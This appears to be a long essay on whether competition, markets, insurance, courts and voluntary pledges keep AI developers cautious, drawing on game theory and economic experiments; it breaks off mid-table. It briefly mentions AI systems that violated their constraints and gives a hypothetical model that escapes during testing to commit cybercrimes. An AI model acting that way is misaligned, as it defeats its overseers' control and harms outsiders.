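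Gauthier answers that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it. Someone who planned to drop the disposition at the right moment would never really have had it, and partners who could discern their intentions would probably notice. This explains why having the disposition is beneficial. A critic can accept that explanation and still see keeping the promise as a disadvantage that comes with having been trusted. In 2013, Gauthier replaced constrained maximisation with "Pareto optimization", which aims at outcomes where nobody could do better without making someone else worse off.

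In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden rejects the view of some game theorists that rational cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is a contradiction in terms. He defines payoffs by what a person would prefer in decisions that involve nobody else, which leaves open how a rational person should play against others. He reads constrained maximisation as a form of team reasoning, in which each player asks what "we" should do.

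In his example, two footballers on the same team must each go left or right without talking. If both go left, they have a 10% chance of scoring. If both go right, the chance is 11%, and otherwise it is zero. Both should go right. But a player who asks only what he himself should do, given what he expects of his teammate, has no decisive reason to go right, because his teammate's choice depends in turn on what he is expected to do. In team reasoning, each player instead asks what the two of them should do together, and so goes right. Whether this could work between AI companies depends on whether their managers could see themselves as a team for this one purpose while competing in everything else.

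### When willing parties still need penalties

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined a society whose members share a sense of justice and want to do their part. Even they may suspect others of cheating and be tempted to stop cooperating. Public penalties remove the grounds for suspicion, because each person knows that everyone else faces them. Rawls thought such penalties could be mild and that officials might never have to impose them.

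A mild penalty could help a great deal. In the assurance game from the first section, each firm needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. A fine of 1 for racing would lower that threshold to one-third. A firm certain that its rival would race would still race, because it would lose 1 by racing and 2 by holding back. Hobbes wanted a penalty large enough to deter a breach by itself, but a smaller one may be enough for firms that already want to cooperate, and none of them would have to pay it as long as they all cooperated.

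Self-interest alone can therefore fail to prevent unsafe deployment, even if every company sincerely wants to be careful. Firms could reassure one another through a private agreement in which each put down a deposit, but someone would have to decide when a firm had forfeited it. Hobbes argued that nobody is fit to judge their own case, or one in which they would profit from one side's victory, because that profit is what he called an unavoidable bribe. An auditor that relies on fees from the company it audits would fail this test.

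### Can a company have a disposition?

Gauthier's argument is about people. A company's disposition, if it has one, consists of its leaders' intentions, its written policies and its owners' wishes, all of which can change. AI companies have already rewritten some of their pledges. If there is a 10% chance each year that new leaders or owners will abandon a safety promise, the promise has about a 59% chance of lasting five years. The chance that two companies both keep their promises that long is about 35%, if the changes are independent.

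A chief executive who insists on keeping a costly promise is most likely to lose the job when the cost is highest, because the owners would then gain most from appointing someone else. Rivals who rightly trust the chief executive could therefore still be wrong to expect the company to keep its promise.

Companies also have some advantages over individuals. In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) objects that Gauthier never explains how people come to internalise the disposition to cooperate. A company can do this partly by publishing its rules, letting outsiders inspect its work, and hiring people who would resign if it broke its word. It can also write a promise into a charter that is hard to amend, but if a court would enforce the charter, the company is relying on external enforcement again.

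Hobbes and Gauthier both rely on excluding cheats from the benefits of cooperation, which is harder to do to an AI company. A company that keeps racing still benefits from its rivals' caution, and if the rivals sped up in response, they would endanger all the companies. They could instead exclude it from something else, such as shared safety research or warnings about cyberattacks, but this would deter it only if it valued those things more than the lead.

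### People outside the bargain

Even firms that always kept their promises to each other might do great harm to everyone else. Suppose releasing a dangerous system would earn each of two firms $5 billion and impose $100 billion of expected harm on other people. If the firms agreed not to release it, each would give up $5 billion and get nothing in return. Self-interested firms would have no reason to make that agreement, so their reliability in keeping promises would not prevent the harm.

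Gauthier tries to protect outsiders with a condition he adapts from John Locke. Under it, people may not improve their own position by making others worse off, unless they must to avoid becoming worse off themselves. In his example, a person who pollutes a river and ruins the fishing downstream has to pay for the damage or dispose of the waste another way. By the same rule, the two firms would owe the public $100 billion.

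It is hard to explain why a selfish firm would respect this condition. Gauthier argues that people will not willingly keep agreements with someone who gained an advantage by harming them. That gives the firm a reason only if it needs the cooperation of the people it would harm. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people not yet born. A bystander in a country where the firm does no business may have as little to bargain with.

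Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives the example of self-driving cars. Because passengers own the cars or pay to ride in them, the software may give too much weight to their safety and put pedestrians at greater risk. The manufacturer and the passenger could both be satisfied with this. Rahwan argues that society as a whole has to agree on who benefits from such systems and who bears the burdens.

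T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. This test does not depend on bargaining power, so a person whom a release puts in serious danger could reasonably reject a principle that lets companies impose such dangers for profit, even if that person has nothing to offer them. But rejecting every risk would be unreasonable, because that would also rule out cars, aircraft and most medicines. Applying the test therefore means weighing how serious the danger is, what precautions the company has taken, and what other people would lose if it did not release the system.

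Scanlon's theory assumes that people want to be able to justify their conduct to others, so it isn't meant to persuade the Foole. It can explain why a release is wrong, but it gives a company that cares only about profit no reason to stop. A government could give outsiders the bargaining power they lack by letting the company operate only if it keeps them safe, but the company would then be holding back because of external enforcement.

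## Do customers, investors, insurers and courts reward caution?

A company that has made no bargain with the public may still protect it if caution is profitable. Customers could pay more for a safer product, investors could accept a lower return from a safer company, insurers could charge it lower premiums, and courts could award less in damages against it. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company told investors that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. In the same draft, Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear and said that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue.

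### Customers pay for what they can check

Suppose a safety measure adds $10 a year to the cost of serving each customer, and reduces expected losses by $20 for the customer and $50 for other people. A customer who could verify the measure would pay up to $20 more for it, so a company that adopted it would make money.

If customers can't tell which companies have taken the measure, they will pay less for a company's claim to be safe, because it may be false. If they think 40% of the companies that claim to be safe really are, the claim is worth $8 to them, which is less than the measure costs. Careful companies then drop the measure, claims become harder to believe, and customers offer even less. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang word for a bad used car.

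Better information would solve only part of the problem. If the measure cost $30, it would still be worthwhile overall, because it would prevent $70 of harm. But even a perfectly informed customer would pay only $20 for it.

Economists have mostly studied accidents that hurt customers, and Trout finds mixed results in their work. Companies that sell close substitutes may take more care than is efficient, because each can win customers from the others by offering a safer product. Companies with less similar products behave more like monopolies and take too little care. A good reputation can make up for missing information, but less well as the number of competitors grows. Safety research also has a large upfront cost, and a company with a small share of the market has fewer sales to spread it over. So we can't tell from theory alone whether competition for customers makes AI developers more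 or less careful.

Businesses have reason to care about failures that hit them directly. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, found that large American banking groups that invest more in AI suffer higher operational losses per dollar of assets. The losses came from outside fraud, problems with clients and system failures, and included rare, severe events as well as small, frequent ones. A bank with this experience should be willing to pay for a more reliable model, but it has much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger attack a hospital.

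### Has safety helped Anthropic sell?

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Dario Amodei's claim that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its work on safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Amodei is describing a product his own company sells. A model that follows instructions is also more useful, so a business might choose it without thinking about safety at all.

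Anthropic's revenue rose by 1,300% in a year, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, but this doesn't show whether customers reward caution, because its models were improving rapidly over the same period. To separate the effect of caution from that of better models, researchers would need to compare customers' choices between models with similar abilities and prices but different safety records.

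Sales in 2026 are no easier to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced scrutiny that year after experimental systems violated their constraints, yet Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a weak quarter by the company's standards. He blames customers' dislike of several of its models, an impressive rival model from OpenAI, and problems over data retention. The first two reasons concern how good the models are, and the third concerns the customers' own data.

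Two businesses provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic reports that they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. A customer that large could insist on more testing before each release, or just as easily on getting the next model sooner. Anthropic also relies on individual users to recommend its Claude models at work. They learn from daily use whether a model is accurate and pleasant to work with, but almost nothing about the risk of a catastrophe.

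### An AI that cannot cheat

A customer might choose a restricted AI because it makes other people more willing to deal with that customer. Ao and Wu (2026) model this demand in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model, strangers meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once, each through an AI agent. A user can choose a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which can also defect. Each player sees which kind the other has chosen before either acts.

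Some users are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who like to cooperate if they think the other player will. In Ao and Wu's illustrative example, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth an extra 3 from mutual cooperation.

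Without AI, conditional cooperators in this example cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. Below that share, everyone defects and earns 1. A moral AI can change this because other players can see that its user can't cheat. Other conditional cooperators then cooperate with her, but selfish players exploit her.

If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, and it is above one-sixth but below one-half, the proportion of them who choose the moral AI is

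1 − (1 − *x*)/(5*x*).

Selfish players never choose it. The table follows demand as conditional cooperators become rarer. The earnings leave out the extra satisfaction from cooperating.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | Share of everyone using it | Their average earnings | Selfish players' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
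| 30% | 53% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When 40% of players are conditional cooperators, the moral AI makes both they and selfish players richer than they would be without it. Its restriction attracts buyers by making them trustworthy, but it also makes them easy to cheat, so selfish players gain much more. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one-sixth, where demand for the moral AI disappears.

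When people can't always see which AI the other player uses, the restriction is less valuable. If they see it only half the time, demand for moral AI disappears when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population. But selfish players then have fewer chances to exploit moral-AI users, so the decline in conditional cooperators also stops at a third.

The outcome can be much better if people are free to refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Both types of player then earn 3, so neither displaces the other. Other equilibria still favour selfish players, so the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this result. Real businesses can usually choose their partners and often deal with them again, which makes this better outcome more plausible than the basic model suggests. The erosion may also take many years to affect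 a company's sales.

Even in the hopeful outcome, the moral AI protects only the other party to the deal. Two agents that never cheat each other could still agree to something that harms a third person.

### Do share prices fall after AI accidents?

Researchers usually answer this with an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return they would have expected without the news. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls 4% while the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −5%.

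Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Investors reacted most to failures of accuracy, which paying customers are likely to notice first, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

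*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger effect, an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. But the study covers only five American firms, so a single firm's collapse could account for most of the average. If one firm lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each, the average would also be −21%.

Research on cyberattacks gives another reason to treat such figures cautiously. Share prices at different companies often move together, so several attacks in the same week provide less independent evidence than they seem to. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) found no significant overall loss after correcting for statistical biases of this kind.

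Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one company can move the shares of others, so comparing that company with the rest of its industry may exaggerate or hide the effect on its own shares. Suppose an accident cuts one developer's shares by 4%. If its rivals' shares rise 2% because customers switch to them, the developer appears to have lost 6% relative to the industry. If the accident instead frightens investors away from the whole industry and rivals' shares fall 3%, the developer appears to have lost only 1%.

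Anthropic has warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A careful developer would then be harmed by its rivals' mistakes, as it is in Gan's model.

### Can investors reward care before anything goes wrong?

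*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that investors can reward caution. It compares American companies' share prices around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which drew investors' attention to both the promise and the dangers of AI. The companies are grouped by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which include scores for how well a company handles matters such as data privacy. Over about two weeks, the worst-rated fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9%, compared with about 1% for the best-rated fifth.

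The link between ratings and returns was stronger among companies more exposed to AI, and scores for privacy and data security mattered most. Analysts did not revise their profit forecasts differently for well-rated and badly rated companies. But option prices showed that investors had become more worried about sudden large losses at the badly rated ones. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors began to demand a higher return for holding those companies' shares.

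A small change in the return investors require can be worth a lot of money. A company expected to earn $1 billion a year forever is worth $12.5 billion to investors who require 8% a year, and about $11.8 billion to investors who require 8.5%. If investors require the higher return because of extra risk, removing that risk would gain the company's owners about $700 million.

However, Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology firms to study companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. The losses in their model are also the company's own, such as fines, legal damages and a poorer reputation. When investors fear fines, some of the pressure they put on companies comes from the law. Among companies highly exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated shares and bet against the best-rated ones returned about 55% in 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as compensation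 for bearing risk, but a manager watching share prices in those years could easily have concluded that the market rewarded companies for being less cautious.

Investors in an AI developer also have trouble seeing how careful it is. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research, according to Wang and Soni, although the company had said about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The version it filed publicly in October contained 93 pages of risk factors. A long list of risks doesn't show that a company is careful, because disclosing a risk also makes it harder for shareholders to claim the company misled them.

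Anthropic's shareholders could not easily vote for more caution, because one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as thezvi explains. That majority also protects the founders from shareholders who want less caution.

Anthropic's contracts make it costly to slow down. Most of its agreements to buy computing power can't be cancelled, and a deal with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. During a six-week delay, Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI about $4.3 billion, though it could use the capacity to serve customers in the meantime. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, because its revenue depends on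 usage while many of its costs are fixed.

Investors have no financial reason to consider the risk that AI kills everyone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if that happened. No investor could profit from having predicted it, so the price of either should barely reflect the risk.

### What have courts cost AI companies?

A court can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it, but only if the victims sue and win. Suppose an accident causes $1 billion of harm. If the victims have a 20% chance of tracing it to the developer, and then a 50% chance of proving their case, the developer would pay $100 million on average.

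Developers can learn little from most of the known payments about how much an unsafe system would cost them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had misinformed him about a discount. The company that used the chatbot paid, rather than whoever had built it. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who blamed chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. The companies did not disclose the terms.

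Anthropic agreed to pay far more in 2025, $1.5 billion, to settle a lawsuit by authors. That was about a third of its revenue for the year, though only about eight days' revenue at the rate it reached in the third quarter of 2026. The authors complained that Anthropic had copied pirated books, so the settlement gives developers a reason to respect copyright but little reason to be cautious about dangerous models.

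*Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) notes that nobody consistently tracks what AI incidents cost, so a reliable total is impossible. Anthropic's revenue gives some idea of how large a judgment would have to be to matter. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a $100 million judgment would have cost it about one day's revenue.

A single judgment can lead to much larger losses if it encourages others to sue. If a court awarded one family $10 million and 1,000 families had similar claims, the developer could face $10 billion in damages. Lawsuits can also make a company's internal records public, which would help customers and investors judge its safety. But a developer may release several new models before a court decides whether an old one was unsafe.

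### When can insurers make a developer careful?

Insurance can turn a possible future loss into a yearly bill. If a developer buys $10 billion of cover against an accident with a 1% yearly chance, the insurer expects to pay out $100 million a year and must charge at least that much. A measure that halved the risk could cut the premium by $50 million a year, so even a manager who planned to leave in three years would see the benefit.

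This works only if the insurer can check that the developer has taken the measure. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and the developer has less reason to pay for safety than it had without insurance, because the insurer will cover the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness their coverage encourages.

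Insurers can encourage caution by making a client bear part of every loss, inspecting its work, refusing to cover it until it meets a safety standard, or funding safety research themselves. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Its ratings help buyers see differences in safety that they could not check themselves.

A fair premium does not by itself stop developers from racing to release models. A developer would still release a model three months early if doing so earned it $500 million and raised its premium by $50 million. Trout thinks insurers' inspections and safety standards can do more, because an insurer doesn't care which of its clients wins. It can hold all of them to the same minimum standard, although that standard may be lower than the public would want.

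Insurers have also failed to reward caution. Trout cites critics who found that some underpriced policies to win business, and that others encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information that might be used against them in court. Rewarding caution is harder with AI because insurers have little past data for estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

When Trout was writing in late 2025, brokers expected developers' existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false answers and copyright violations, but insurers were starting to exclude AI from more policies. An exclusion can encourage care by leaving the loss with the developer, but only up to the amount the developer can pay.

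These policies mostly don't cover catastrophes. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much the insurer pays for any single mistake. With a limit of $5 million per claim, a company that faced 50 lawsuits for losing customers' data would get $5 million in total. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus for all their business, and a $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it.

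Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer to cover a few major developers against catastrophes, ideally a mutual owned by those developers. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. He doubts developers would set one up unless the law required them to buy the insurance.

### Which harms are left out?

The pressure on a developer depends on who suffers the harm and how large it is. The table adapts Trout's classification of accidents.

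| Harm | Example | Main pressure on the developer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent, to customers | Wrong advice from a chatbot | Lost sales | Customers may not notice every error |
| Large and rare, to customers | A coding agent's bug shuts down a client's platform | Lost sales and lawsuits | Customers can't judge the risk in advance |
| Small and frequent, to outsiders | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted text | Lawsuits | Many victims never sue |
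| Large and rare, to outsiders | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Lawsuits, up to what the developer can pay | Insurance limits and exclusions |

Outsiders harmed by AI may sometimes have no single developer to sue. If AI agents from several companies set off a financial crash by reacting to one another, the victims would struggle to show whose agent caused which loss. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms of this kind under current law.

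Liability insurance has the same gap, because it covers only what the law would make the client pay. If there were no courts, a developer would have no liability to insure against in the bottom two rows of the table. Customers could still leave a developer that harmed outsiders, but only if they heard about the harm, cared about it, and had a better alternative.

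## What do people do when they play the race in an experiment?

The arguments so far mostly assume that firms work out what is in their interest and act on it. Because researchers can't make real AI companies repeat the same race under different rules, they can instead pay volunteers to play a simplified version and see whether greater danger makes the players more careful.

### A race with a private risk

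In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han matched volunteers online in pairs and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who went further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

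Unsafe moves also earned more in each round, but they could lead to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race, while a player who finished behind faced no such risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe. The table covers the 338 participants in the main analysis and leaves out the opening round.

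| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe share of moves | Setback risk for a winner with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 51% |

The 10% group played unsafe more often, and the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and about 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and risk attitudes.

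The rules partly explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who stays safe wins the whole prize by half a step. That player can expect about 103 units if the maximum risk is 60% and about 99 if it is 90%, compared with 59 if both stay safe, so the higher risk hardly reduces the temptation. However, most players made more than one unsafe move. Against the same rival, a player who makes five, which is close to the average, can expect 77 units at 60% and 58 at 90%. The higher risk should have mattered more to those players than it did.

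This result counts against the idea that a larger private loss reliably makes competitors more careful. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because a company can't usually take a whole market by skimping on safety once. A company that finishes second can also have an accident with its own system, whereas the loser in the experiment faced no risk from unsafe work.

### Did players copy their rivals?

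After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In their fullest analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%.

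That estimate applies to players whose own last move was safe and whose position in the race was average. In a simpler analysis, the multiplier is 2.3. Fernández Domingos and Han had also registered a statistical model in advance to test risk attitudes. In that model, the multiplier is only 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model allows for some pairs being generally less safe than others, so the larger estimates may partly reflect pairs in which both players happened to favour unsafe moves, rather than one player responding to the other.

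The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just made safe moves, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of making an unsafe move by about 26%, but this result is barely significant and disappears if the analysis leaves out players' opening moves. After their own unsafe moves, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again. An unsafe opening move raised the odds of later unsafe moves by about 24%, which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

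Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these patterns establishes cause and effect, because each move depends on everything that came before it. Their fullest analysis also leaves most of the variation between rounds unexplained. They built a simulation in which players imitate strategies that earn more, and it reproduces the general pattern. But it fits best when players are almost indifferent to what they earn. In that version, a player comparing two strategies has only a 52.5% chance of adopting the one that earns 10 units more.

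If companies respond to one another's unsafe moves, their responses could deter such moves, as the theory of retaliation requires, or simply spread the danger. The experiment can't show which would happen. It suggests that a company's caution may depend more on what its rivals have just done than on the size of its own risk. Volunteers playing for £2 may take the risk less seriously than managers whose company is at stake, though the managers also have far more to gain by winning.

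### Practice changes how people play

Each pair in that experiment played only one race, and people often play a game differently once they have learned it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of these experiments, a pair played repeatedly, with a fixed chance of continuing after each round. Each participant then started again with someone new.

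The table gives estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round. Each player gets 0 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In their first game, people barely respond to the chance of playing the same partner again. By their fifteenth, they cooperate four times as much when that chance is 89.5% as when it is 10.5%. The weak response to risk in the AI race experiment may therefore be partly due to inexperience. Leading AI companies release new models often enough to learn how their rivals behave, but if one generation of models decides the race, they will play that round only once.

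Under the discount-factor condition given earlier, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation with these payoffs when the chance of another round is at least one-third. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when that chance is 50%, yet even experienced players cooperate only about half the time. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it remains attractive despite serious doubt about what the other player will do.

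That condition leaves out what a player loses by cooperating alone, but people take this loss into account. By the seventh game, increasing the loss by 1 lowers cooperation by about 8 percentage points, and increasing the gain from cheating by 1 lowers cooperation by about 12. A company that expects to be ruined if it alone slows down may therefore race even where restraint is possible according to the theory.

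The theory is better at predicting when cooperation will fail. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Dal Bó and Fréchette, reports that where cooperation is not an equilibrium, it declines as players gain experience and settles at a low level. Early cooperation among AI companies would therefore be poor evidence of lasting restraint if the payoffs still favoured racing.

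### When everyone knows where the danger begins

A disaster that hits every player gives each a reason to care about the others' conduct. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) analyses a disaster that happens only if countries' combined efforts fall short of a threshold. If countries know the threshold and the disaster would be far worse than the cost of preventing it, each does best to contribute its share as long as the others do, so the threat of disaster enforces an agreement to prevent it.

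In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip anyone bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

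The group could reach 150 if each student bought 15 chips, which would cost €6 each. If the other nine have done so, the tenth has a reason to buy 15 too, even if nobody threatens a penalty, because doing so avoids the €15 loss and earns another €0.75.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Above 100, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction and the direct payment are together worth €0.20 to the buyer, so a selfish student won't pay €1 for an expensive chip, even though it is worth €2 to the group. Without expensive chips, the group can't get past 100, and below that level even a cheap chip costs its buyer more than it returns. Selfish students therefore buy nothing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

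| What students knew exactly | Average pledge | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

Students who didn't know the threshold bought only about half as many chips as they had pledged. Of those who knew it, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged, although nobody could punish them for breaking their word. Two of the groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

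Even modest uncertainty about the threshold can ruin cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. In that experiment, 40% of groups avoided disaster when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but none did when it lay between 140 and 160.

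Hurlstone and colleagues then let 240 people in groups of six contribute over ten rounds, so that each could see whether the others were keeping their pledges. Among groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90% reached it. Only 30% contributed that much when the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, compared with 70% when a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance.

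Knowing the threshold also helps less when safety is expensive. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) reports a newer experiment with 750 people. Every group reached a known threshold that required half of its money, but only 64% reached one that required three-quarters. When the higher threshold was uncertain, 28% of groups contributed the threshold's average value.

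Communication also matters. Barrett describes an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which players knew the threshold but could not talk to one another, and only five of ten groups succeeded. Barrett thinks the lack of communication was almost certainly the main reason the other five failed.

These experiments give the best support for restraint without outside enforcement, but AI companies don't meet the main condition, which is knowing where the threshold is. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe, or even how likely each possible threshold is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did especially badly when they did not know those likelihoods. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, always know where the safety threshold is.

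Companies could agree on their own limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training. But if exceeding it slightly would raise the danger only slightly, each company would again be tempted to exceed it while the others held back. Companies would have to believe that disaster began at the limit for it to restrain them as the 150-chip threshold restrained the students. The students also bore the whole loss themselves, so we can learn little from their success about dangers that fall mainly on outsiders.

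### Tabletop exercises and AI players

Tabletop exercises give players more choices than safe and unsafe. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI developers, such as Alphabet and Baidu, that are competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) is an account of nearly four years of play by the game's three lead facilitators. It stresses that computing requirements concentrate power over AI in a few hands, which a laboratory game between two equal players can't reproduce. Such an account can reveal moves that a simple model leaves out, but it can't measure how much a particular rule changes behaviour.

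Language models can play the simple race many times at little cost. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in races with two to five players. Some models chose unsafe development about equally often but responded quite differently to risk, a rival's last move and their own position. Unsafe play did not consistently rise or fall as the number of players grew.

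The rules make any effect of group size hard to isolate, because adding players also makes safe work less profitable. As in Han and colleagues' model, players share 4 units of income per round and each pays 1 to work safely. If everyone works safely, each player earns 1 unit per round in a group of two, breaks even in a group of four, and loses 0.2 units in a group of five.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recall the rules well but had trouble tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing how they had to report a move could alter their later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. An unsafe move may therefore come from a mistake about the score rather than a decision to take a risk, so these results are a poor guide to what a company's managers would do.

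## Have AI companies kept safety promises that nobody enforced?

The students in the climate experiments fell far short of their pledges when they didn't know the threshold for disaster. AI companies also make safety promises without knowing where such a threshold lies, and since 2023 they have put many of these promises in writing.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The promises would last until regulations covering the same issues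 came into force.

The White House attached no penalties to the commitments and created no system for checking compliance. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company could release a model as powerful as the best existing one without the commitments applying to that model.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It divided the commitments into 30 actions and checked whether each company had published evidence of taking each one before the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of the 30 actions), Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The table shows how widely the results varied between actions.

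| Promised action | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
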